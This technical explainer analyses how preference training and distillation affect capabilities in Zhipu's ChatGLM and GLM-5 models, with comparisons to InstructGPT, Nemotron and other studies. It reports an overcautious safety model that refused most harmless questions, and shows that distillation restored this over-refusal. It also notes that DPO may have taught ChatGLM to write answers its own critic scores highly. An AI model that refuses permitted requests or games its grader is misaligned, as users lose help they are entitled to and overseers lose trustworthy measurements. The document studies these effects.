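In one example, the question asks for $y$ in $4x - 3y = 12$ when $x$ is 0, 1, 2 and 3. Anthropic's Claude 2 answered −4, −2, 0 and 2, but only the first value is right. The critic gave the solution a sensible score of 3, but its explanation was incomplete because it identified the errors at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$ and missed the one at $x = 2$.

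To train the critic, Zhipu collected exam questions from junior high school to university level, with solutions from several models. Two existing scoring models graded the solutions, and Zhipu used 10,000 of their most extreme grades as labels without further checking. People labeled another 5,000 solutions from the middle of the range, where automatic grades are less reliable. They also labeled 800 solutions for testing.

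The 32B critic judged correctness accurately in 90.5% of test cases, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 and 62.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The general reward model scored 65%, but it predicted human preferences, so its score isn't directly comparable.

### Fine-tuning first, then DPO

The critic then selects the data for two stages of training:

1. Zhipu takes questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and from public exams, groups similar ones, and samples evenly across the groups.
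2. The model writes 5 to 10 solutions to each question, and the critic scores them.
3. Zhipu keeps the questions that have both right and wrong solutions, and collects the right ones.
4. It fine-tunes a model on these accepted solutions, mixed with the original SFT data, for 8,000 steps of 64 examples.
5. The fine-tuned model writes new solutions. For each question, Zhipu pairs a right solution with a wrong one, choosing the pair with the largest difference in score.
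6. DPO trains the model on these pairs for 500 steps of 64 pairs.

Mixing in the SFT data in step 4 is the main way to keep the model from becoming a mathematics specialist like the InternLM2 model, because training still covers ordinary tasks while the model learns to solve problems. Xu and colleagues say they compared training with and without the SFT data, but the ablations in their table remove only mathematical data, so they do not show how much the mixing helped.

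They call it "critically important" that both solutions in a DPO pair come from the fine-tuned model. A textbook solution can differ from a model's wrong attempt in style as well as correctness, and DPO can train the model on the style difference.

### Results for the 32B model

Xu and colleagues started with an SFT version of ChatGLM3-32B from December 2023, which is newer than the 32B model in the RLHF paper. They tested it on the two English mathematics sets, Chinese school problems (Ape210k), and MathUserEval, their own set of 545 questions from exams and annotators' conversations with ChatGLM.

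| Test | SFT | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 75.8 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| MATH (%) | 29.0 | 39.5 | 40.6 |
| Ape210k (%) | 78.0 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| MathUserEval (1–10) | 3.25 | 4.01 | 4.23 |
| AlignBench language (1–10) | 7.37 | 7.42 | 7.80 |
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 8.05 | 8.03 | 8.08 |

Fine-tuning on accepted solutions produced nearly all of the improvement in English mathematics, accounting for 6.6 of the 6.8 points gained on GSM8K and 10.5 of the 11.6 gained on MATH. DPO's gains on these tests are within sampling error.

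The language score followed the opposite pattern, rising by 0.05 with fine-tuning and 0.38 with DPO. Pairs of mathematics solutions alone are unlikely to have improved writing and role play. The ablation below refers to "general DPO data", so the full run probably also included ordinary preference pairs, which are the more likely cause.

DPO also raised the score on a human-graded Hungarian school exam from 58 to 73. The exam has only 33 questions, so a few of them could account for most of the rise.

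The size of DPO's gain on MathUserEval depends on the judge. The table above appears to use GPT-4's scores, which rose by 0.22. Math-Critique's scores rose from 3.74 to 4.37, a gain nearly three times as large. The two judges may use the scale differently, but Zhipu chose the DPO pairs using Math-Critique's scores, so the model may also have learned to write solutions that Math-Critique scores highly.

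These results show that Zhipu could improve ChatGLM's mathematics and its general answers together. Because the comparison starts from SFT and the mathematics scores never fell, the results are not evidence that the model had lost capability during alignment and then recovered it.

### DPO without the mathematics pairs

One ablation comes closer to testing for a tax. Xu and colleagues took the fine-tuned model and ran DPO with general preference data only.

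| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Ape210k (%) | MathUserEval (critic's score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 82.4 | 39.5 | 87.0 | 3.74 |
| Then DPO on general data | 81.5 | 37.8 | 87.8 | 4.14 |
| Then DPO with mathematics pairs added | 82.6 | 41.0 | 89.4 | 4.37 |

General DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 0.9 points and the MATH score by 1.7. This is the closest Zhipu comes to measuring a mathematical loss in ChatGLM. The drops are consistent with an alignment tax, but both are smaller than their standard errors. The GSM8K drop is about 12 questions, and the standard error is 1.1 points. The MATH ablation used 500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points.

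The 1.7-point drop on MATH also seems to compare scores from two different sets of questions. With 500 questions, every percentage score must be a multiple of 0.2, and 39.5 isn't one. It matches the fine-tuned model's score in the main results, so Xu and colleagues seem to have copied it from a larger test. The final DPO model scored 41.0 in the ablation and 40.6 in the main results, so changing the questions can move the score a little even when the model stays the same.

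The two DPO rows are easier to compare because both MATH scores are consistent with a 500-question test. Adding mathematics pairs raised the score by 3.2 points, or 16 questions. That is about 1.5 standard errors, so the evidence is weaker than the authors' claim of a significant improvement suggests.

The Chinese scores are also evidence against a general loss of mathematical ability. General DPO raised the MathUserEval score by 0.40, which is probably too much to be chance on 545 questions, although the critic may have been rewarding better presentation. The Ape210k score rose by 0.8, but the Ape210k figures are hard to trust because, elsewhere in the same table, a model fine-tuned without any of the new mathematical data scored 85.9, while models fine-tuned with one of the two kinds of new data scored 74.6 and 75.8.

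Over 90% of Zhipu's training data was in Chinese, so if the drops in English are real, they could come from less practice in English rather than from weaker mathematics. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. The earlier paper's AlignBench scores don't suggest that alignment training weakened the 32B model's mathematics either.

### How DPO can make a good answer less likely

DPO still warrants concern in mathematics because its loss can fall while both the preferred and rejected answers become less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the loss falls whenever the preferred answer's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's.

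Suppose the log-ratio of the preferred answer falls to −5 and that of the rejected one to −9. The margin is 4, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(-5-(-9)\big) = -\log\sigma(4) \approx 0.018$$

compared with 0.69 at the start. DPO counts this as a near-perfect result, although the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. The loss would be exactly the same if the preferred answer had gained 1 and the rejected one had lost 3.

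Mathematics illustrates this well because right and wrong solutions often begin the same way. Suppose two solutions start with "3 × 12 = 36", and then one subtracts 5 correctly and the other doesn't. The shared opening contributes the same amount to both log-ratios, so it cancels in the margin, and the DPO loss does nothing to restore the opening's probability if it falls. If training makes the opening $e^5$ times less likely and the wrong ending another $e^4$ times less likely, the log-ratios are −5 and −9, as in the example.

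Any probability that these answers lose must shift to other responses. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a small network that chose among ten possible responses to four prompts. The preferred responses first became more likely and then less likely, while responses absent from the training pairs gained probability.

They explain the decline through the gradients. With $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers,

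$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^-}\Big/\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is ten times as sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability, $\pi^-$, as to the same change in the preferred answer's probability, $\pi^+$. As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the gradient on $\pi^+$ vanishes, so DPO increasingly suppresses bad answers and stops improving good ones.

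This argument partly depends on taking the gradients with respect to raw probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal and opposite, and Yan and colleagues note that the gradients for single tokens are on the same scale. They also derive an infinite gradient on the rejected answer, but only for $\beta$ below 1, so of the values Zhipu tried (0.5, 1 and 2), this result applies only to 0.5. The shared wording of the two answers probably better explains why their probabilities fall together.

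#### Falling probability and falling accuracy

A model can improve at mathematics even as the preferred answers become less likely, because a problem has a huge number of acceptable written solutions. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese and English model, on pairs of solutions sampled from the 33B model in the same family. The average log-probability of the preferred solutions fell by 0.05 per token, which makes a 200-token solution about 22,000 times less likely. Yet the share of correct answers rose from 12.2% to 14.4% on MATH questions and from 58.8% to 64.6% on SuperCLUE-Math, a test not used in training.

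In one test of DPO on the 33B model, the preferred solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones from the model itself. Training made the preferred solutions more likely, but the share of correct answers on SuperCLUE-Math fell from 84.4% to 79.0%. With 1,072 questions, this drop is between four and five standard errors, so DPO clearly can damage mathematical ability. When both solutions came from the 33B model, the share rose to 86.6%, which supports Zhipu's decision to build its pairs from the model's own output.

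### Zhipu's cross-entropy term

Xu and colleagues found that training with the DPO loss alone was unstable, and added a cross-entropy term on the preferred answer to steady it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the ordinary SFT loss. In the example above, it would rise by 5 because the preferred answer became less likely, while the DPO loss would fall by only 0.68. With equal weights, the total loss would therefore rise instead of falling.

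*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) offers a helpful way to think about the combination. Adding the term is equivalent to minimizing the DPO loss under the constraint that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] \ge c$$

where $c$ is a chosen minimum. DPO widens the margin, and the constraint stops it from doing so by letting the good answer sink.

This is the same kind of loss as the supervised term in PPO, but it uses solutions the model has just written itself instead of human-annotated answers for tasks the model might forget. It therefore helps keep those solutions likely but wouldn't directly protect ChatGLM's ability to give its name or produce JSON.

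#### The unclear weight

Xu and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They describe $\lambda$ as the weight of the cross-entropy term, but in their formula it multiplies the DPO loss. The cross-entropy term had 2, 1 or 0.67 times the weight of the DPO loss if the formula is right, and 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times if the description is right. Either way, the two weights differed by at most a factor of two.

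Whether the training code averages the cross-entropy over tokens matters more, but the paper doesn't specify this. With $\beta = 1$ and equal weights, the cross-entropy term as written pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up twice as hard as the DPO term at the start of training, and about 55 times as hard once the margin reaches 4. Averaged over a 200-token solution, its push would be a hundredth of the DPO term's at the start and about a quarter of it at a margin of 4. The unaveraged version is close to ordinary fine-tuning with some preference training added, while the averaged version is DPO with light regularization.

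Xu and colleagues report the best results among the settings they tried, but not which setting produced them. They also report no run without the cross-entropy term and no log-probabilities, so their results can't show whether falling likelihood caused the instability or how much the term helped. Yan and colleagues nonetheless write that earlier work has shown an SFT loss to make DPO significantly more stable, citing the two Zhipu papers, neither of which compares DPO with and without that loss. Their own analysis shows that the term keeps a gradient on the preferred answer even when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, but they give no results for it on a full-sized language model.

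### The same term at other laboratories

Other developers have added similar loss terms. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added a likelihood loss on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, to stabilize DPO and keep those answers from becoming less likely. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports testing weights of 0.5 and 1, and choosing 1, for a model that grades other models' answers. These reports show that developers outside Zhipu know of the problem, but they don't show that the remedy improves the final model.

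*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) compares DPO with and without a likelihood term, a comparison Zhipu didn't report. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the preferred solutions less likely, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on them. Adding the term prevented this and raised test accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that the term was a sensible choice for Zhipu, which also fine-tuned on accepted solutions before DPO, although it then sampled new ones for its pairs.

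In *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO improved the model even though both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely. The paper's final method still includes a likelihood term as a precaution against rapid changes in the model's output.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding the term worsened performance over several rounds of DPO, each with new solutions. In the third round, the term kept the preferred solutions more likely, with a log-probability of −126 compared with −166 without it. The authors think it also narrowed the range of solutions the model would produce, which hurts when later rounds depend on fresh samples. Zhipu describes its pipeline as iterative, so the term could become harmful if the pipeline ran for many rounds.

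Meta's experience also suggests that DPO can leave an ability intact without any data for it. Llama 3 kept its performance on long documents even though its DPO data contained only short ones, as long as the SFT model was already good at long ones. Meta suspects this is because DPO took fewer training steps than SFT. Zhipu's DPO stage was also short, with 500 steps after 8,000 of fine-tuning.

### Correctness labels in later RLHF

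Zhipu also tried to avoid pushing bad answers down too hard in its later reinforcement learning. In the December 2024 scaling study, Hou and colleagues multiplied negative rewards by a constant below 1 when training with GRPO, citing DPO's trouble with negative gradients. With a constant of 0.5, for example, rewards of −1 and 1 would become −0.5 and 1. They report that this made training more stable.

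The same study gives the best evidence that RLHF can improve a Zhipu model's mathematics. Its reward model also learned from correctness labels. GLM4-9B scored 48.2% on MATH after SFT and between 51.4% and 53.5% after eight runs of PPO or GRPO. If the test used all 5,000 questions, even the smallest gain is more than four standard errors. Scores on GSM8K changed little, from 85.3% to between 85.0% and 87.2%.

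However, the study didn't include a run with a reward model trained only on preferences, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the correctness labels. Performance also dropped significantly on AlignBench questions outside mathematics and logic when training used sixteen sampled answers per prompt. A related reward model that graded each step of a solution was better at picking correct answers on MATH but inconsistent on science and programming questions, for which it had no step-by-step labels.

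The gains also shrank as the trained model grew. With a 32B reward model, the average improvement in mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4% for the 9B model to 1.9% for a 200B model. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model may limit further progress.

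## Distillation from earlier checkpoints in GLM-5

In 2024 ChatGLM had one stage of preference training after SFT. GLM-5, Zhipu's flagship model released in February 2026, went through three stages of reinforcement learning with different goals, so it had more chances to lose what it had learned. In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu and Tsinghua University warn that such a sequence can cause "cumulative degradation of previously acquired capabilities".

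Zhipu's remedy is on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own sampled answers to match a teacher's token probabilities. The student is the newest version of the model, and its teachers are checkpoints, copies of the model that Zhipu saved at the end of earlier training stages.

### The training sequence

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. After pretraining, its training ran in this order:

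1. SFT covered general chat, reasoning, coding and agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools such as a search engine.
2. Reasoning training used reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools. Judge models or test programs marked each answer right or wrong.
3. Agent training used software-engineering, terminal and search tasks whose results a program can check.
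4. General training aimed at correct answers, a natural and empathetic tone, and quality in tasks like writing, translation and role play.
5. Distillation from earlier checkpoints came last.

The general stage is closest to the RLHF of 2024, but its rewards are better at detecting small faults. Zhipu combined reward models and language-model judges with fixed rules. A rule can check exactly whether a reply is valid JSON, for example, though Zhipu doesn't list the rules it used. Zhipu also used answers by expert human writers as examples of style, because training only on model-written answers tends to make a model verbose and formulaic.

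Zhipu removed the KL penalty from the reasoning stage to speed up learning, and its formula for the agent stage has none either. The earlier example shows the appeal of removing it, since a KL weight strong enough to protect ChatGLM's name also blocked most of an improvement elsewhere. The penalty is usually there to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, which matters less when a program checks the answers. Without it, Zhipu relied much less on constraining training to preserve abilities and much more on repairing them afterwards.

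Zhipu had already used a related technique, iterative self-distillation, as part of training the agent abilities of GLM-4.5, the previous generation. *GLM-5* describes that as a way to improve agents, not to repair capability regression.

### How the final stage works

One update goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a prompt from an earlier stage's reinforcement-learning data.
2. The student writes one answer.
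3. The final checkpoint of that earlier stage reads the student's answer and computes a probability for each token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
4. For each token, the program takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. This number replaces the advantage, which in ordinary reinforcement learning comes from the reward.
5. The update makes tokens with a positive number more likely and tokens with a negative number less likely.

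In symbols, the signal for token $y_t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a user asks for JSON, but the student has learned to start with a friendly sentence. The teacher gives an opening bracket a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, so if the student's answer opens with a bracket, the signal is $\log(0.6/0.2)$, or +1.10. The teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 0.05 and the student gives it 0.5, so if the answer opens with "Sure", the signal is $\log(0.05/0.5)$, or −2.30.

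The table completes this invented example by adding two more possible openings. The last column shows the average push on each token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

| First token | Teacher | Student | Signal | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{` | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.10 | +0.47 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 | −0.53 |
| "Here" | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.61 | −0.09 |
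| A line break | 0.30 | 0.05 | +1.79 | +0.15 |

On average, the updates move each token in the right direction, but an update from a single sample can favor the wrong one. When the student samples "Sure", the update lowers that token and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. "Here" goes up by 0.58 and the bracket by only 0.46, although the teacher strongly prefers the bracket. Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that a negative signal suppresses a token without specifying what should replace it. The student learns the right replacement only over many samples.

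For distillation, Zhipu used a batch size of 1,024 with one answer per prompt. In the reasoning stage, it had sampled 32 answers per prompt because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Distillation doesn't need a group because comparison with the teacher provides a training signal for every token.

Zhipu later wanted more detailed signals in ordinary reinforcement learning too. According to Zhang, the company's post on GLM-5.2 says it replaced group comparisons because of long agent tasks, switching to PPO with a critic that gives each token its own advantage.

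#### The KL penalty returns without a reward

For a single token, this signal averaged over the student's samples is the negative KL divergence between student and teacher. The 2024 penalty used the same quantity, with the SFT model in place of the teacher. The final stage is therefore much like training with a KL penalty and no reward.

Distillation removes two of the penalty's weaknesses. It applies to prompts from earlier stages as well as the current one, and a mistaken reward cannot outweigh it. But like the penalty, distillation is weak on answers that the student rarely samples. Suppose the teacher answers "who are you?" with "ChatGLM" 98% of the time. If the student still gives that answer 25% of the time, distillation pushes the log-odds of the name up with a force of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for a supervised loss on the written answer. If the student gives it only 1% of the time,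 the force is 0.08 for distillation and 0.99 for the supervised loss. Distillation should therefore restore an ability quickly if the student still shows it sometimes, but slowly if it has almost disappeared.

For longer answers, the match with the KL penalty is only approximate, because Zhipu's formula gives each token its own log-ratio and leaves out the token's effect on later ones. If an early word leads the student into a bad paragraph, the tokens in that paragraph get negative signals, but those signals don't count against the early word.

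### Compared with the supervised term of 2024

| | Supervised term, 2024 | Distillation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During RLHF | After the other stages |
| What Zhipu must keep | Prompts and written answers | Prompts and earlier checkpoints |
| Text the model trains on | Answers by people | The student's own answers |
| What it covers | A few chosen tasks | Prompts from earlier reinforcement learning |
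| Extra computing | Little | New answers, plus a teacher pass over each |
| Faults it can pass on | Clumsy or wrong written answers | The earlier checkpoint's mistakes |

Distillation is the more practical choice for a broad ability like mathematics. Nobody has to write thousands of example solutions, and the student learns to continue from its own half-finished attempts, including the bad ones. Distillation also allows different wordings, because the teacher can give a high probability to several next tokens, while a written answer contains only one at each position.

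Storing a GLM-5 checkpoint takes only about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Running the teacher is more demanding, but the teacher can process a finished answer in one pass, which is much faster than generating one.

Distillation's advantage is less certain for the abilities that ChatGLM lost in 2024. Zhipu wants the final stage to restore skills from both SFT and reinforcement learning, but says that the prompts come from the teachers' reinforcement-learning data, which an SFT checkpoint doesn't have. The prompts might therefore not include a question like "who are you?", which the model learned to answer in SFT, just as the RLHF prompts may not have, and a dozen written answers would cover it more reliably.

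Zhipu says it wants to recover skills from the reasoning and general stages of reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain why it leaves out the agent stage. If the student starts as the checkpoint from the general stage, as the order of the stages implies, then its teacher for general prompts is initially identical to it. The training signal on those prompts is therefore zero at first, and becomes nonzero only if training on the other prompts changes the student.

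Zhipu writes that distillation "effectively mitigates capability regression", but its description of the stage includes no before-and-after scores, so evidence on how well the method works has to come from other models. The timing is also slightly unclear, because Zhipu describes using the method throughout the sequence in the introduction but presents it as the final stage in the detailed description.

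### How much a sequence can lose

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on four subjects in turn. The table gives its scores on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the model answers by searching.

| After training on | Mathematics (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No subject yet | 6.5 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 |
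| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 |
| Online retail tasks | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Following instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 |

The retail stage, which taught the model to use up to fifteen tools, erased nearly everything it had gained in the other two subjects. On a 30-problem competition, the model's average fell from seven problems solved to fewer than two. Retail training began with fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear from these scores which caused the losses. The search stage began the same way, however, and barely affected mathematics.

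The last row is more encouraging because training on instructions more than doubled the search score without any new search training. The model must therefore still have had much of its search ability, and a short repair stage should be able to reverse this kind of loss.

Wang and colleagues also looked at where the model's predictions changed. They took text the model had written after the mathematics stage and had each later checkpoint predict the same tokens. Where the mathematics checkpoint had been confident, later ones nearly always still ranked the same token first. Almost all the change occurred at the small share of positions where the mathematics checkpoint had been unsure. A teacher's signal would therefore be close to zero on most tokens and large on a few.

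### Nemotron-Cascade 2

The drift was much milder in Nemotron-Cascade 2, Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained without a KL penalty, and they ordered the training stages to limit interference between subjects. Scores still fluctuated. Training on checkable answers often shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics, and RLHF could weaken its ability to follow instructions.

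They used the same log-ratio as Zhipu, but distilled partway through training, after the stages for instructions and a mixture of other tasks and before those for RLHF, long documents, code and software engineering. This can rebalance the model before the later stages, but it doesn't repair any losses those stages cause.

The teacher for mathematics was the original SFT checkpoint, so this closely parallels Zhipu's aim of recovering skills from SFT. In 30 steps, distillation raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0%, back to the teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. But the 2.1-point gain amounts to less than one problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence that distillation recovers a lost ability.

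The effect on general answers was much larger. On ArenaHard v2, which compares models' answers to difficult prompts and creative-writing tasks, the two methods started from the same checkpoint:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that distillation is far more efficient. However, the teacher was a separate copy of the SFT model that they had already trained with RLHF, and the 52 steps don't include that training. The comparison would be fairer for GLM-5, where the teachers are by-products of stages that Zhipu had to run anyway. Also, the ability the student acquired from the teacher isn't necessarily one it had lost.

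Their experience does support Zhipu's choice to sample one answer per prompt. They first sampled four answers to each of 128 prompts, and later found that sampling one answer to each of 512 prompts was slightly more stable and gave similar results.

They also protected structured output more directly, by rewarding it. Structured-output tasks made up about 15% of the data in their mixed reinforcement-learning stage, and the mixture didn't lower their scores on any benchmark they tracked. For a skill like writing JSON, which a program can check, this is probably a better first choice than any kind of distillation.

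### A controlled test with a small model

In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) compared a GLM-5-style repair with its alternatives. He started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five experts that other developers had trained from it, for logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. The student learned from one expert after another, then went through a 35-step recovery stage in which the checkpoint from the end of each earlier stage was the teacher for that stage's prompts.

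Qiu also tested replay, which protects old abilities during training. In each new stage, the student regularly returned to prompts from earlier subjects, with a copy of itself from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. The table gives average scores on all 14 benchmarks and on the 11 that don't concern safety.

| Method | Models to keep | All 14 | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert after another | The current expert | 42.87 | 43.84 |
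| The same, then recovery | Every stage's checkpoint | 48.64 | 47.29 |
| Replay during training | The current expert and the previous student | 48.95 | 47.76 |
| All experts together | Every expert | 49.02 | 47.30 |

The recovery stage gained 5.77 points, which closed 94% of the gap to training with all the experts together. Differences of less than about 0.46 points on the full average are within evaluation noise, so the last three methods are effectively tied. Doubling the recovery stage to 70 steps didn't help. On four A100 GPUs, recovery raised total training time from 3.4 to 4.5 hours.

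This is the best available evidence that Zhipu's kind of repair works, although it comes from a far smaller model that learned from experts rather than through reinforcement learning. Replay, which preserves abilities along the way, did just as well without storing every checkpoint, so the evidence doesn't show that repairing them afterwards is better. But replay took 5.8 hours, and its number of steps grows with the square of the number of stages. Both methods slightly lowered the score on the newest subject.

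Qiu also merged the experts' parameters by arithmetic, with no further training. The merged model scored 52.29, higher than any trained student. He notes that his setup favored merging because all five experts started from the same model and changed very little.

#### A teacher's faults

More than half of the 5.77 points came from the three safety benchmarks, but that gain came with a serious increase in refusals of harmless questions. The safety expert was overcautious and answered only 25% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 89% for the original student. After training on all five subjects in turn, the student had lost this excess caution along with much of its safety training, and it answered 95%. The recovery stage restored both, and models that went through it answered only 16% to 27%.

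The distillation worked as intended, but it can restore a teacher's faults along with its skills. When Qiu gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the benefit of recovery fell from 5.77 points to 1.06. Zhipu's method carries the same risk, because each teacher is a checkpoint from before the later stages corrected its faults.

#### Forgetting that was a change of format

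One of Qiu's results shows that a change in answer format can look like regression. On MuSR, a reasoning test, the student's score fell by 7.41 points between the logic stage and the end of the code stage. The student had learned in the mathematics stage to put its final answer in a box, but the test's scoring program reads only a line containing "answer:" and treated the boxed answers as random guesses. When Qiu counted the boxed answers, the score had risen by 1.95 points.

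The same habit also exaggerated the model's improvement on BBH, another reasoning test. Its score rose from 54.14 to 63.15 during the mathematics stage, but the scoring program reads boxed answers, and the earlier model had marked its answers differently. Counting those answers would have raised the earlier score to 61.20, so most of the apparent improvement came from the change of format.

These are measurement errors when a researcher is testing whether a model can still reason, but they are real failures, like ChatGLM's invalid JSON, when software has to read the replies.

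The recovery stage hardly helped with the format. With the original scoring program, the MuSR score rose from 39.33 to 39.86, far below the 46.74 that the model had reached after the logic stage. The logic training prompts ask for a different format, which may be why the student didn't learn from that stage's checkpoint to write the line that MuSR requires. Developers who want to protect a format would benefit from including prompts that ask for it.

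Distillation can sometimes restore a behavior even when the prompts are about other subjects. Qiu cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, in which fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on internal documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79. Distillation from the earlier model on unrelated prompts raised it to 83.

### Does the student learn from the teacher?

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, question whether the teacher matters at all. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with larger models as teachers and checked the training signals on the final-answer tokens. Some signals had the wrong sign, discouraging a correct answer or encouraging an incorrect one. This was true of 31% of the signals with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 51% with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. Yet training only on the answers with wrong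 signals improved the student about as much as training on the rest.

Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave the same signal of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. On AIME 2024, this worked about as well as distillation. They conclude that distillation may help mostly by suppressing the student's low-probability tokens, which needs no teacher.

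Their measure probably exaggerates the errors. If a student's reasoning leads to a wrong answer, that answer is a likely next token, and a teacher can give it a high probability even if it would rate the solution as wrong. They also found more wrong signals with larger teachers, and suggest this is because those teachers differ more from the student. An earlier checkpoint of the same model should differ much less, but they didn't test one.

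Even if their explanation is right for mathematics, it can't account for everything in Qiu's results. If a training program suppressed the unlikely words of a student that answers 95% of harmless questions, the student would answer more consistently, not start refusing most of them. Similarly, if ChatGLM calls itself "an AI assistant" three times out of four, a fixed penalty on unlikely tokens would tend to make it do so more often, while distilling from a checkpoint that says "ChatGLM" would reverse this.

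## What experiments on other models show

Zhipu did not publish a comparison of ChatGLM trained with and without its supervised term, so evidence on how well such a term works has to come from other models.

### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, using PPO with a KL weight of 0.02. To reduce the alignment tax on public tests, they added a term for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, so that the policy maximizes

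$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(u)\big]$$

Here $u$ is a passage of pretraining text and the weight $\gamma$ is 27.8. Training used eight passages for every answer the policy generated, or about 2 million passages in all, and took twice as long as PPO alone.

The table gives scores for the 175B models when the prompt included a few solved examples. The first three tests score reading comprehension by word overlap with a reference answer, and the translation test scores overlap with a reference translation. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a paragraph, and in RTE it decides whether a statement follows from a passage.

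| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| QuAC | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

PPO lowered the model's SQuADv2 score by 17.8 points. The test has almost 12,000 questions, so the standard error is around half a point and the loss is far clearer than any of ChatGLM's drops on AlignBench. Adding pretraining text to PPO training recovered all of this loss and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. Without solved examples in the prompt, the recovery on SQuADv2 was incomplete: GPT-3 scored 64.30, the PPO model 43.68 and the model trained with added pretraining text 59.85. Human labelers liked this last model's answers about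 as much as the PPO model's.

Some of the loss came before RLHF. On DROP without solved examples, GPT-3 scored 27.53, the SFT model 15.79 and the PPO model 13.08. Zhipu counts only losses after SFT, so by its definition PPO caused a small part of this drop. PPO also slightly improved the HellaSwag score. These comparisons are approximate because PPO started from a different SFT model, trained on the written answers for 2 epochs instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in.

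#### What a larger KL penalty failed to recover

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to fix the losses with the KL penalty alone. They trained the 1.3B model without the pretraining term and raised the KL weight in steps to 2.0, 100 times the usual value. DROP and SQuADv2 scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell a lot. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model gave similar results. At the same model size, a pretraining term with a weight of 20 or more reversed the losses on these tests.

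This agrees with the earlier argument about missing prompts. InstructGPT's RLHF prompts came from customers, who mostly asked for things like stories and brainstorming, while the pretraining term uses all kinds of text.

Mixing in pretraining data also undoes some of RLHF's improvements. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, the share of truthful and informative answers at 1.3B rose from 19% with GPT-3 to 52% with PPO, but reached only 29% with the pretraining mix. The 175B model kept most of its gain on the same prompt, with 75% after PPO and 69% with the mix, though its results varied with the wording of the instructions. Internet text contains these misconceptions, so training on it plausibly revives them.

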